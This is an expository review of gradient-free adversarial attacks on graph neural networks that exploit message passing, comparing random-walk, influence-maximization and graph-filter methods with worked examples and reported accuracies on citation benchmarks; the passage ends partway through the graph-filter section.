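# Gradient-free attacks on graph neural networks that exploit their architecture, and how far they transfer

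## What graph neural networks share, and what an attacker may know

A graph neural network (GNN) takes a graph, along with a list of numbers describing each node, and outputs a prediction for each node or for the whole graph. Recommender systems, social network analysis and drug discovery all use GNNs. Like other neural networks, GNNs make mistakes when someone carefully alters their input. Adding or removing a few edges can push a GNN's accuracy below that of a network that ignores the graph, as Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025) note in *EvA*. Most attacks find such edges with gradients, which measure how a model's error would respond to a tiny change in each input. A smaller family of attacks instead relies on the fact that many GNNs process a graph in nearly the same way, so an attacker who can see the graph can estimate where a change will reduce accuracy.

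The usual test bed is a citation graph. Each node is a paper, each edge is a citation between two papers, and each node's features record which words the paper contains. Each paper also has a label, its subject area. The network receives a few of these labels in training and must predict the rest, a task called node classification. In *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, Kipf and Welling (2016) used three citation graphs on which researchers still test attacks in 2026: Cora (2,708 papers, 5,429 links, seven subjects), Citeseer (3,327 papers, 4,732 links, six subjects) and Pubmed (19,717 papers, 44,338 links, three subjects). They trained on only 20 labelled papers per subject, or 60 in total for Pubmed, so a good deal of the information available to the network comes from the links.

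### One layer of message passing

Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, showed that at least eight existing graph models fit a single scheme, which they called message passing. In each layer, every node collects messages computed from its neighbours' current representations, adds them up, and uses the sum to update its own representation. After two layers a node's representation therefore depends on nodes two links away, after three layers on nodes three links away, and so on. For node classifiers, Ma, Ding and Mei (2020), in *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, write one layer as

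$$H_i^{(l)} = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_i} \alpha_{ij}\, W_l\, H_j^{(l-1)}\Big)$$

Here $H_i^{(l)}$ is the representation of node $i$ after layer $l$, and $H_i^{(0)}$ is its raw features. The set $\mathcal{N}_i$ contains the neighbours of $i$ and $i$ itself, a convention called self-loops. The matrix $W_l$ holds the trained weights, which all nodes share, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, typically replacing negative numbers with zero. The number $\alpha_{ij}$ determines how much node $j$ contributes to the update of node $i$, and the main architectures differ mainly in how they set it.

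Kipf and Welling's graph convolutional network (GCN) uses the weights $\alpha_{ij} = 1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$, where $d_i$ is the degree of node $i$, counting the node itself. These weights form the normalised adjacency matrix, which has a row and a column for every node. A common variant takes the plain average, $\alpha_{ij} = 1/d_i$. *Simplifying Graph Convolutional Networks* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) removes the nonlinear steps between the GCN's layers. The resulting model, SGC, multiplies the features by the normalised adjacency matrix $K$ times and passes the result to one linear classifier.

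*Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs* (Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec, 2017) introduces GraphSAGE, which randomly samples each node's neighbours and combines their representations using a mean, a maximum or a small recurrent network. It then concatenates the result with the node's own representation. *Graph Attention Networks* (Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues, 2017) introduces the graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour. A small network scores each neighbour from the features of both nodes, and a normalising step makes the scores sum to one.

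*Predict then Propagate* (Klicpera, Bojchevski and Günnemann, 2018) proposed APPNP, which first makes a prediction for each node from that node's features alone. It then spreads the predictions with the GCN's weights, mixing a fixed share of the original prediction back in at every step. *Representation Learning on Graphs with Jumping Knowledge Networks* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2018) proposed JKNet, which can use any of these rules within a layer. Its last step combines the representations from all the layers, so different nodes can draw on neighbourhoods of different sizes.

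A graph of five nodes is enough to follow the arithmetic. Its edges are 1-2, 1-3, 1-4 and 4-5, which makes node 1 a small hub and leaves node 5 at the end of a chain. With self-loops the degrees are 4, 2, 2, 3 and 2. Suppose each node has a single feature, the number of times the paper uses some word, and that the counts are 4, 0, 2, 6 and 2. Leaving out $W$ and $\sigma$ and taking the plain average, one step gives:

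| Node | Neighbours, itself included | Degree | Count before | Count after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 | 4 | (4 + 0 + 2 + 6) / 4 = 3 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 2 | 0 | (4 + 0) / 2 = 2 |
| 3 | 1, 3 | 2 | 2 | (4 + 2) / 2 = 3 |
| 4 | 1, 4, 5 | 3 | 6 | (4 + 6 + 2) / 3 = 4 |
| 5 | 4, 5 | 2 | 2 | (6 + 2) / 2 = 4 |

The step narrows the range of the counts from 0–6 to 2–4. This smoothing pushes linked nodes towards similar predictions, which helps when linked papers tend to share a subject (a property called homophily). A second step would carry node 5's count to node 1 through node 4. The GCN's own weights give slightly different numbers. Node 1 would get 4/4 + 0/√8 + 2/√8 + 6/√12, or about 3.44, because those weights are larger for neighbours of low degree and need not sum to one.

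Anyone who has the graph and the features can compute the table, because it uses no trained weights. Some evidence suggests that this part of the network accounts for most of its performance. Wu and colleagues conjectured that the benefit of a GCN comes mainly from averaging, and found that SGC roughly matched the GCN's accuracy on many tasks. Klicpera and colleagues found that adding their propagation step at prediction time improved networks that had never used the graph in training. Ma and colleagues use the term structural inductive bias (structural bias for short) for a regularity of this kind, which is present in the architecture before any training. They argue that it becomes a security problem once the attacker can see the graph.

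However, these networks don't all combine information from neighbours in the same way. Hamilton and colleagues describe the mean version of GraphSAGE as nearly equivalent to the GCN's rule, but the version that takes a maximum over neighbours works differently. A GAT's neighbour weights depend on training, so nobody can determine them from the graph alone.

### What the attacker may change, and what the attacker may see

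In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) re-ran seven well-known attacks under uniform conditions, and their definitions are a fair guide to current usage. The victim is the model under attack. In an evasion attack, the victim trains on the clean graph and then makes predictions on an altered one. In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters the graph before the victim trains on it, so the damage can also enter the trained weights. A targeted attack is meant to change the predictions for chosen nodes, while an untargeted attack is meant to lower overall accuracy.

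On citation graphs, a victim model that has access to the whole clean graph during training, including the test nodes, could in principle resist every evasion attack by memorising that graph. Akhondzadeh and colleagues therefore keep the test nodes out of training. Ngo and colleagues follow the older practice of including them, so the two papers' evasion results measure slightly different things.

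The budget limits how much the attacker may change. Ngo and colleagues add up the changes to features and edges and cap the total at $\Delta$:

$$\sum_{u}\sum_{v} |X_{uv} - X'_{uv}| + \sum_{u<v} |A_{uv} - A'_{uv}| \le \Delta$$

where $X$ is the table of features, $A$ is the adjacency matrix (1 where two nodes have a link, 0 where they have none), and the primes mark the altered versions. Other authors count differently. Chang, Rong and colleagues (2019), in *A Restricted Black-box Adversarial Framework Towards Attacking Graph Embedding Models*, allow $\beta$ edge changes, which they write as $2\beta$ matrix entries because an undirected edge appears in the matrix twice. Akhondzadeh and colleagues allow a percentage of the edges that touch the attacked nodes, and sometimes also forbid raising any node's degree by more than half. Ma and colleagues cap the number of nodes whose features the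 attacker may alter and put well-connected nodes off limits, on the reasoning that someone who runs a few bot accounts on a social network cannot edit a celebrity's profile.

These budgets cannot be converted into one another. Adding one edge is a large change for node 5 in the small graph, since that node has only one link, but a trivial change for a paper with hundreds of citations. Ngo and colleagues observe that high-degree nodes are harder to attack and that the usual choice of targets tends to under-represent them, which makes the attacks look more effective than they are.

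Terms for access vary even more. Ngo and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one who has the victim's parameters and the labels. Their grey-box attacker has the training data and labels but no parameters, and can therefore train a surrogate, a stand-in for the victim. Their black-box attacker has neither parameters nor labels. Ma and colleagues use "black-box" for an attacker who has the input data and can sometimes request the victim's predictions (each request is a query), though the attacker in their own experiments cannot see predictions. Chang and colleagues use "practical white-box" for an attacker who knows everything except the parameters, and "restricted black-box" for one who has only the training input and "limited knowledge of the model".

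So different papers can classify the same attack differently. Nettack, an early and much-cited attack from 2018, uses labels and a surrogate model. Ma and colleagues classify it as grey-box, as do Ngo and colleagues, but Chang and colleagues classify it as practical white-box. Researchers can also disagree about what an attack requires. Ma and colleagues write that the method of Chang and colleagues needs access to node embeddings (the representations that a model computes), but the quantity it maximises contains only the graph and the features.

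None of these terms specifies whether the attacker knows which kind of GNN the victim is, which is the knowledge that matters for attacks that exploit architecture. "Limited knowledge of the model" can include knowing that the victim averages over neighbours or that it has two layers. An attack is architecture-agnostic if its construction assumes nothing about the kind of GNN. An attack can meet every paper's definition of black-box without being architecture-agnostic.

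### Why edges make gradients awkward

A gradient describes the effect of very small changes. This suits images well enough, because a pixel can become slightly brighter, but an edge in a graph is either present or absent. Trying every combination of edge changes is impractical, since Cora has about 3.7 million pairs of papers that an attacker could link or unlink, and nearly seven trillion ways to choose two of those pairs. The standard approach is to treat edges as if they could take any strength between 0 and 1, compute the gradient of a loss (a numerical measure of the model's error) with respect to every possible edge, and convert the result back into zeros and ones.

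In the five-node graph, the gradient overestimates the effect of adding an edge. Suppose the attacker wants to raise the averaged count at node 2, which is currently 2, and considers adding an edge of strength $a$ from node 2 to node 4. The new average is $(4 + 6a)/(2 + a)$. Its slope at $a = 0$ is 2, so a linear estimate from the gradient gives an average of 4 for a full edge ($a = 1$). The actual average is 10/3, about 3.33, because the new neighbour also increases the denominator.

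The effect of adding an edge also depends on which other edges have been added. Adding an edge from node 2 to node 3 alone leaves node 2's average unchanged at (0 + 4 + 2)/3 = 2. Adding it after the edge to node 4 lowers the average from 3.33 to 3. An attacker using a gradient computed on the original graph would estimate that the edge has no effect in either case.

In GNNs the errors can be worse than this. Akhondzadeh and colleagues found edges where the gradient predicted a lower loss but the flip raised it, and pairs of edges that lowered the loss when flipped separately but raised it when flipped together. They also note that accuracy has no usable gradient, so the attacker must substitute a smoother loss, and the common choice, cross-entropy, can use up the budget on nodes that the victim already misclassifies. They add that the gradient has an entry for every pair of nodes, linked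 or not, so memory use grows with the square of the number of nodes unless the attacker works on one block of pairs at a time. Rounding can also erase progress. In an example from *Attack by Unlearning* (2026), a gradient step raises an absent edge from 0 to 0.2, and an attacker who rounds after every step sets it back to 0. The paper's remedy is to accumulate the steps in an unrestricted variable and round once, at the end.

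Most of these problems have workarounds, and awkward gradients are still useful. An early genetic search, which combines and selects sets of edge changes without using gradients, did worse than the gradient-based attacks. Akhondzadeh and colleagues redesigned that kind of search and report an additional drop in accuracy of about 11% on average over the best previous attack. The design of the search evidently mattered a great deal, since dropping the gradient was not enough by itself.

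### Three meanings of "gradient-free"

In its loosest sense, "gradient-free" means that the attacker takes no gradient of the victim model. This definition would include attacks that train a surrogate model and use its gradients instead. Nettack would then qualify, although Ngo and colleagues describe it as gradient-based, and most readers would agree with them.

A stricter sense of "gradient-free" rules out gradients of any model, including surrogates. Ma and colleagues' attack meets this definition because it ranks nodes by a calculation on the graph. So does L¹D-RND, a deliberately naive baseline from Ngo and colleagues that changes edges at nodes chosen by degree and features. Akhondzadeh and colleagues' genetic search also qualifies, although it must repeatedly query the victim model about candidate changes.

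The term "gradient-free" is also used for attacks that compute no gradient while attacking but do use trained weights. Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, use it this way for their feature attack. The attack needs the top singular vector of the product of the network's weight matrices, which is roughly the direction in feature space that the trained network amplifies most. The attacker must therefore obtain trained weights, either from the victim or from a substitute.

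Under the most workable definition, an attack is gradient-free if the attacker chooses what to change without differentiating a loss through any model, whether victim or surrogate. Such an attack may still need weights, labels or predictions, and those needs are often a better guide to how realistic it is than whether it uses gradients.

Researchers disagree about how much such an attacker should assume about the victim's architecture. An attacker who assumes that the victim takes plain averages can calculate that the edge from node 2 to node 4 moves node 2 by exactly 1.33, but that figure is useless if the victim is a GAT that gives node 4 almost no weight, as it might. An attacker who assumes less gets a cruder estimate of the damage, but one that is more likely to hold for whatever GNN the victim uses. Researchers take five main approaches. The random-walk approach ranks nodes by how far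 their influence spreads through repeated averaging. The graph-filter approach targets the polynomial in a graph matrix that many architectures use to smooth features. The closed-form approach simplifies the network until the best perturbation has an exact spectral solution, although part of that solution comes from trained weights. The structure-only approach relies on quantities such as degree and assumes as little about the victim as possible. The last approach replaces assumptions with evidence about the victim, gained by training a surrogate or sending queries.

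## The case for random walks: message passing reveals influential nodes

Ma and colleagues proposed in 2020 that structural bias is itself a source of information for an attacker, and the random-walk approach uses this idea. Earlier attackers had also exploited the way GNNs use a graph, but they learned about it by querying the model through trial and error. Ma and colleagues derived what they needed from the architecture, without queries.

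Their evasion attack uses neither the victim's parameters nor its predictions. It selects a few nodes, then adds the same fixed vector, $\epsilon$, to the features of each. The theory covers only the choice of nodes.

### From gradients to random walks

The derivation starts from a gradient that this attacker cannot compute: how far the output of node $j$ moves when the features of node $i$ change slightly. Xu and colleagues had already worked out its average value in 2018, while studying why GCNs with many layers often do worse than GCNs with two. For a layer that takes plain averages, the chain rule gives

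$$\frac{\partial H_j^{(l)}}{\partial X_i} = \frac{1}{d_j}\, S_j^{(l)}\, W_l \sum_{k \in \mathcal{N}_j} \frac{\partial H_k^{(l-1)}}{\partial X_i}$$

The matrix $S_j^{(l)}$ has a one for every number the nonlinear step lets through and a zero for every number it blocks. Applying the rule through all $L$ layers turns the gradient into a sum over paths of $L$ steps from $j$ to $i$, where a step may also stay at the same node. Each path contributes a product of the weight matrices, the $S$ matrices, and a factor of $1/d$ for every node it leaves.

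The weight matrices are the same for every path, so they do not affect how nodes compare. The switches do vary, and the attacker cannot see them. Xu and colleagues therefore assume that every path is active with the same probability $\rho$. The average gradient is then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial H_j}{\partial X_i}\right] = \rho\, W_L \cdots W_1\, [M^L]_{ji}$$

where $M$ is the matrix of plain-average weights $1/d_i$, with zeros for unlinked pairs. The entry $[M^L]_{ji}$ is a probability. It is the chance that a random walker who starts at $j$, and at each step moves to a random neighbour or stays put with equal probability, stands at $i$ after $L$ steps.

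In the five-node graph from the previous section, a two-step walker can get from node 1 to node 5 only through node 4. The probability of this walk is 1/4 × 1/3, or 1/12, which is node 5's influence on node 1 in a two-layer network. The reverse walk has probability 1/2 × 1/3, or 1/6. Node 1 has twice as much influence on node 5 as node 5 has on node 1, because node 5 has fewer neighbours to average over.

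Whether a real switch is on depends on the features and the weights, so the assumption cannot be exactly true. Xu and colleagues found that the influence patterns of trained GCNs were close to those of random walks from the same nodes in the examples they plotted. They also showed that the GCN's usual edge weights, $1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$, change each path's probability by a factor that depends only on the degrees of its two end nodes. Learned attention weights, as in a GAT, correspond to a biased walk.

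Ma and colleagues then had to connect a node's output to the victim's errors. Their loss for node $j$ is the highest class score minus the score of the correct class, which is zero when the prediction is right. To a first approximation, adding $\epsilon$ to node $i$ changes the total loss by

$$\sum_{j} \left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_j}{\partial H_j}\right)^{T} \frac{\partial H_j}{\partial X_i}\, \epsilon$$

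The first factor depends on which nodes the victim misclassifies, and the attacker does not know that either. So the derivation assumes that every node draws its label from the same distribution, and that the victim's rate of confusing one class with another does not vary across the graph. The first factor then has the same average at every node, and the expected change in loss is

$$\delta_i = C \sum_{j=1}^{N} [M^L]_{ji}$$

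The constant $C$ contains the weights, $\epsilon$ and the label statistics, none of which depends on $i$. An attacker can therefore score each node by the sum of its column in $M^L$ and rank the nodes by that score. Ma and colleagues call it the random walk column sum, or RWCS.

| Node | Degree | One-step column sum | Two-step column sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.58 | 1.51 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
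| 3 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 3 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

In one step, node 1 supplies a quarter of its own average, half of node 2's, half of node 3's and a third of node 4's, for a total of 1.58. Nodes 2 and 5 each have one link, but node 5 scores higher because its neighbour averages over fewer nodes. RWCS resembles PageRank, which ranks nodes using an endless random walk that occasionally restarts. With more steps, RWCS scores approach multiples of node degree. Mafi and colleagues use spectral analysis to reach a related rule, in which importance is proportional to the square root of degree.

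The derivation has two weaknesses. The proof multiplies the averages of the victim's errors and its switches as if the two were independent, although both depend on the same features. The result also holds only if the constant $C$ is positive. If $\epsilon$ pushed predictions towards the correct class, altering the top-ranked nodes would reduce the loss more than altering any others. The attacker can therefore use the graph to choose which nodes to alter, but needs other knowledge to choose how to alter them.

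### Why the loss rises while the errors level off

Ma and colleagues used RWCS to attack a GCN on Citeseer with larger and larger feature changes. As expected from the derivation, the loss rose almost linearly, and much faster than when they chose nodes by degree or by betweenness, the number of shortest paths that run through a node. However, accuracy dropped at first and then hardly changed.

The loss keeps growing as a wrong prediction becomes more wrong, but each node can add only one error. An attacker who ranks nodes by column sum may also choose several that influence the same targets, and so use most of the budget on predictions that were already wrong.

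Ma and colleagues formalise this as diminishing returns. A function of a set is submodular if adding an item to a large set never gains more than adding it to a smaller set inside it. For such functions, a greedy search that always takes the best next item gets within a fixed factor of the optimum. Ma and colleagues prove that the error rate is approximately submodular, but under demanding conditions. Attacking an extra node must never repair a prediction, and nearly all the predictions that any group of attacked nodes spoils must be ones that a single member could spoil alone. With $r$ attacked nodes, the required share is more than $r/(r+1)$, which is over 96% on Cora, where $r$ is 27. The proof gives a reason to try a greedy search, but little indication of how well the search will do on a real graph.

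The greedy version, GC-RWCS, works as follows:

1. For each target node, mark the 30 nodes with the most influence on it according to $M^4$, and ignore the exact amounts.
2. Choose the permitted node that has marks from the most targets.
3. Delete those targets from the count, on the assumption that the victim now misclassifies them.
4. Rule out the chosen node's immediate neighbours, and repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out.

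If the attacker of the five-node graph may alter two nodes, plain RWCS chooses nodes 1 and 4. A one-step walk with every non-zero entry marked is enough to illustrate GC-RWCS. Node 1 has marks from nodes 1 to 4, so the attacker chooses it and removes those four nodes from the targets. Only node 5 remains, and nodes 4 and 5 both influence it. Step 4 rules out node 4 because it is a neighbour of node 1, so the attacker chooses node 5 second.

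Either pair reaches all five nodes here, so the correction makes no difference. It does help if the attacker can't use the hub, node 1. Plain RWCS then selects nodes 4 and 5, which together influence only nodes 1, 4 and 5. GC-RWCS selects node 4 and then node 2 or node 3, and either choice raises the number of influenced nodes to four.

### What the correction added in practice

Ma and colleagues tested both scores on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, using 40 random splits of each graph with 60% of the nodes for training. The attacker could alter 1% of the nodes, changing 2% of the features at each one by one unit. A degree cap protected roughly the best-connected 10% of nodes, or 30% in a stricter version. The target models were a two-layer GCN and two seven-layer versions of JKNet, one of which, JKNetConcat, concatenates the representations from all its layers. Every method used the same feature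 change, so the differences between rows in this table of accuracies (in %) come from the choice of nodes.

| Choice of nodes | Cora, GCN, 10% cap | Citeseer, GCN, 10% cap | Cora, JKNetConcat, 10% cap | Cora, JKNetConcat, 30% cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 85.6 | 75.1 | 86.2 | 86.2 |
| Random | 81.3 | 71.3 | 68.8 | 70.7 |
| Degree | 78.2 | 67.5 | 60.7 | 64.9 |
| Betweenness | 79.7 | 68.9 | 60.5 | 64.1 |
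| PageRank | 79.4 | 70.1 | 71.6 | 79.6 |
| RWCS | 79.5 | 69.9 | 71.2 | 79.3 |
| GC-RWCS | 78.5 | 65.1 | 52.7 | 59.1 |

On the GCN, the random-walk theory improves little on choosing nodes by degree. GC-RWCS lowers accuracy on Cora from 85.6% to 78.5%, while attacking the highest-degree nodes under the cap lowers it to 78.2%. The standard errors are about half a point, so the two methods perform about equally on Cora. On Citeseer, GC-RWCS lowers accuracy by 2.4 points more than the degree-based attack does.

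JKNetConcat is far more fragile. GC-RWCS lowers its accuracy from 86.2% to 52.7%, the largest drop in the paper. Altering randomly chosen nodes already lowers accuracy to 68.8%, so about half of the drop does not depend on the random walk. The other half is a substantial gain over random selection, and selecting nodes by degree or betweenness achieves only half of that gain.

Uncorrected RWCS leaves accuracy at 71.2%, so it is a weaker attack than random choice, and under the stricter cap it is weaker by almost nine points. This counts against the claim that the column sum identifies the nodes worth attacking. On this model, the column sum helps only when the attacker avoids choosing nodes with overlapping influence.

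The attacker does not need to know the victim's depth. Ma and colleagues tried walks of three to seven steps, and accuracy on JKNetConcat (Cora, 10% cap) stayed between 52.1% and 54.3%. GC-RWCS also beat every baseline on a GAT, where it reduced accuracy on Cora from 87.8% to 58.1%, while betweenness reduced it to 64.8%.

### The gradient inside the feature change

The most serious objection to these results is that $\epsilon$ depends on a trained victim that the attacker supposedly cannot see. To build it, Ma and colleagues took the gradient of the victim's loss with respect to every feature and averaged it over all the nodes. They kept the 2% of features with the largest averages and moved each of them in the direction given by the gradient's sign. The complete attack in these experiments therefore uses gradients, even though the choice of nodes is strictly gradient-free.

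They reply that the gradients substitute for domain knowledge. A real attacker would often know which attributes matter and in which direction, but nobody can say what an individual feature means in these benchmarks. They add that the vector contains very little information (a short list of features and a sign for each) and that it does not depend on which nodes the attacker chooses.

The reply is sound for comparisons between rows of the table, because every row uses the same vector. It is a weaker defence of the headline drops, because an attacker with a worse idea of which features matter would do less damage, and the experiments on citation graphs do not show how much less.

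A small synthetic test comes closer to answering the question. Ma and colleagues generated two random graphs of 3,000 nodes with ten features each, and gave the attacker a couple of the features that mattered most in generating the labels, but no access to the model. On the first graph, under the 10% cap, GC-RWCS cut a GCN's accuracy from 83.6% to 74.0%, compared with 77.9% for degree. On the second, it cut accuracy from 85.2% to 77.5%, about the same as degree at 77.4%. So the attack can work without gradients, although the test was favourable because the labels came from summing features over each node's neighbourhood, which is close to what a GCN computes.

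### Treating the attack as influence maximization

In a follow-up, *Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks as An Influence Maximization Problem*, Ma, Deng and Mei (2021) concede that the earlier experiments were not completely black-box. They build $\epsilon$ from 20 GCNs trained separately from the victim on different splits of the data. A feature qualifies only if at least 80% of these models agree on the sign of its average gradient. The calculation no longer uses the victim, but the attacker now needs labels to train surrogates.

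The paper also replaces the greedy correction, which it describes as a heuristic, with a direct analysis of the error rate. It keeps the assumption about the switches, under which a node's average output is a linear function of the features. If the attacker adds $\epsilon$ to every node in a set $S$, the victim misclassifies node $j$ when

$$\sum_{i \in S} [M^L]_{ji} > \theta_j$$

The left side is the total influence of the attacked nodes on $j$. The threshold $\theta_j$ is the victim's margin at $j$ (the gap between the score of the correct class and that of its strongest rival) divided by how much $\epsilon$ narrows that gap per unit of influence. A confident prediction or a badly chosen $\epsilon$ gives a high threshold.

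Social network researchers call this problem influence maximization. They look for a few people to persuade so that as many others as possible follow. In the linear threshold model, a person follows once contacts who are already persuaded exert enough influence. The GNN version is simpler because influence passes only once, from attacked nodes to targets. Even so, Ma and colleagues prove that finding the best set of nodes to attack is NP-hard, so no efficient exact method is known.

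The attacker also does not know the thresholds, which depend on the victim's weights, so the 2021 paper treats them as random. If high positive thresholds are no more likely than low ones, the expected number of errors is exactly submodular, and greedy search has a performance guarantee. To check this condition, Ma and colleagues trained a GCN on Cora 1,000 times and plotted the thresholds of randomly chosen nodes. In most of the plots, the frequency fell as the threshold rose above zero.

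They turn this into two attacks. InfMax-Unif assumes that thresholds are spread evenly between $-b$ and $a$, so the attacker maximises

$$h(S) = \frac{1}{a+b} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \left( \min\Big(\sum_{i \in S} [M^L]_{ji},\; a\Big) + b \right)$$

InfMax-Norm assumes a normal distribution centred on zero, which has a similar effect but a smoother limit. In the formula, influence on a target counts only up to $a$, and $b$ does not affect which nodes the attacker chooses. Without that limit the formula reduces to RWCS, so using RWCS amounts to assuming that more influence on the same target always helps.

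Suppose the walk has one step and $a$ is 0.25 in the five-node graph with node 1 off limits. Node 4 already has an influence of at least 0.25 on each of nodes 1, 4 and 5. Adding node 5 therefore gains nothing, while adding node 2 gains 0.25 through its influence on itself. The attacker again picks node 4 and then node 2 or node 3, this time without a separate rule against neighbours.

Ma and colleagues set $a$ to 0.01, so a target counts as fully influenced once the attacked nodes account for 1% of its random walk. They tested GCN, GAT and a version of JKNet on the three citation graphs under both degree caps, 18 settings in all. Both attacks beat every baseline in all but three. On Cora with the 10% cap, InfMax-Unif cut the GCN's accuracy from 85.5% to 68.8%, compared with 70.0% for GC-RWCS and 73.4% for the degree baseline. The improvement over GC-RWCS was often one or two percentage points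 and reached about five on Pubmed.

These drops are larger than those of 2020 partly because the feature change is ten times as big. Since the features record words, no real paper could produce a value of 10. When Ma and colleagues repeated the comparison under the 2020 conditions, InfMax-Unif left the GCN on Cora at 77.9%, and choosing nodes by degree left it at 78.7%. The random walk's advantage over counting links on a GCN therefore depends heavily on how large a feature change the attacker can make. Ma and colleagues also note that when the feature change is small, $a$ should be larger and plain RWCS sometimes beats InfMax-Unif.

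### Choosing the nodes and the features together

Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) object in *GAIM* that these attacks choose the nodes and design the feature change separately. An influential node may be a poor match for the one vector that every chosen node receives. GAIM, short for graph adversarial influence maximization, designs a different feature change for each node and uses the effects of these changes to decide which nodes to attack.

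The attacker first trains an SGC as a surrogate. Because an SGC has no nonlinear steps, the score it gives a target node $j$ is a weighted sum of the features of nearby nodes. For each candidate node $i$ and each target $j$ near it, the attacker looks for the change to $i$ that does most to raise some other class $c$ above the class $\hat{c}$ that the surrogate currently predicts. Feature $d$ contributes its change multiplied by

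$$\omega_d = \alpha_{ij}\,(w_{dc} - w_{d\hat{c}})$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the share of node $i$'s features that reaches $j$, and $w_{dc}$ is the surrogate's weight for feature $d$ and class $c$. This is a linear programme simple enough to solve by inspection. The attacker raises a feature to its upper limit if $\omega_d$ is positive, lowers it to its lower limit otherwise, and keeps the few changes that contribute most.

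If the change switches the surrogate's prediction for $j$, then $j$ counts towards the influence of $i$. A candidate's score is the largest number of targets that it can push into any single class. Yang and colleagues require a single class because changes that push different targets in different directions can cancel out when combined. The final change to node $i$ consists of the feature changes most common among its targets.

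In a linear model, GAIM's $\omega_d$ is exactly the gradient of the class margin with respect to feature $d$, although GAIM does not run a gradient procedure. GAIM also needs labels to train its surrogate, so it falls between the random-walk attacks and those that learn from a surrogate.

Yang and colleagues ran 20 trials per setting against two-layer victims, altering 1% of the nodes and 2% of their features. Accuracies (in %) under the 10% degree cap include:

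| Attack | Cora, GCN | Cora, GAT | Pubmed, GCN | Pubmed, GAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 86.3 | 85.0 | 85.0 | 85.1 |
| Random | 82.6 | 71.6 | 81.3 | 66.1 |
| Degree | 80.0 | 64.1 | 74.3 | 53.7 |
| GC-RWCS | 83.1 | 54.4 | 82.1 | 78.9 |
| InfMax-Unif | 83.5 | 52.7 | 81.8 | 78.5 |
| GAIM | 67.6 | 61.2 | 61.1 | 47.8 |

GAIM does the most damage in eight of the paper's nine settings on citation graphs. The exception is the GAT on Cora, where InfMax-Unif is ahead by more than eight points. (The text gives GAIM's average drop on Pubmed as 13.0 points, but the paper's own table implies about 31.6.)

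The results for the older attacks are harder to trust. GC-RWCS and both versions of InfMax do worse than random choice in five of the nine settings. The differences are within the noise on Cora but not on Pubmed. In the 2021 paper, InfMax-Unif reduced a GAT's accuracy on Pubmed to 53.7%, but here the same attack leaves it at 78.5%.

Yang and colleagues state that they copied the original parameter settings, but do not discuss the discrepancy. A weaker feature change could explain part of it. With a small $a$, InfMax favours nodes that have a little influence on many targets, which is no use if that influence is too small to change a prediction. A weaker change cannot explain all of the discrepancy, because choosing nodes at random damaged the GAT on Pubmed more in the rerun than in the original.

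Yang and colleagues also tested GAIM on Reddit, a graph of about 233,000 posts. Altering 0.1% of the nodes reduced a GCN's accuracy from 94.1% to 73.1%, while choosing the nodes by degree left it at 93.7%. They did not test the random-walk attacks on Reddit because of the computation needed to multiply such large matrices. Plain RWCS doesn't need those multiplications, since an attacker can get the column sums by passing a single vector through the graph $L$ times, but the corrected versions require information about which node influences which.

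Most of GAIM's lead seems to come from its feature changes rather than its choice of nodes. When Yang and colleagues made GAIM use one shared feature change, as the earlier attacks do, the GCN's accuracy on Cora rose from 67.4% to 77.7%. Choosing nodes by degree left accuracy at 80.0%, and that 2.3-point difference is smaller than the variation between trials.

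## The case for attacking the graph filter

Random walks describe message passing by where information travels, while signal processing describes it in terms of frequencies. The second description leads to a different attack, in which the attacker looks for edge changes that disturb how a network smooths its features, rather than for influential nodes. In 2020, Chang and colleagues turned this idea into GF-Attack (short for graph filter attack), which adds or removes edges without using labels, predictions or trained weights.

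### Features as signals, layers as filters

A graph signal assigns one number to each node. The word counts in the five-node graph are a signal, and a full feature table is a set of signals, one per feature. Anyone who has the graph can split a signal into patterns, much as one can split a sound into pure tones. Averaging over neighbours multiplies each pattern, called an eigenvector, by a single number, its eigenvalue $\lambda$.

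Take the five-node graph without self-loops, so that each node receives the average of its neighbours only. Its five patterns are:

| Values at nodes 1 to 5 | Eigenvalue $\lambda$ | Amount in the word counts | $(\lambda+1)^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 1, 1.73, 1.73, −1.73, −3 | 0.58 | −0.47 | 2.49 |
| 0, 1, −1, 0, 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 1, −1.73, −1.73, 1.73, −3 | −0.58 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
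| 1, −1, −1, −1, 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the patterns in the amounts shown gives back the counts 4, 0, 2, 6 and 2. Averaging leaves the constant pattern unchanged. In the last pattern, every node has the opposite sign to its neighbours, so averaging reverses its signs. High eigenvalues therefore belong to patterns that vary gently along the edges (low frequencies), and low eigenvalues to patterns that change sharply (high frequencies). In *Graph Structural Attack by Perturbing Spectral Distance*, Lin, Blaser and Wang (2021) rebuilt a small social network from the low and high frequencies separately. The low frequencies reproduced the links inside clusters, and the high frequencies those between clusters.

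A graph filter multiplies each pattern by a weight of its own. Chang and colleagues build filters from a matrix $S$ that is zero wherever two different nodes have no link, and take a polynomial $h(S)$ of it. They then write a model as two steps:

$$\tilde{X} = h(S)X, \qquad Z = \sigma(\tilde{X}\Theta)$$

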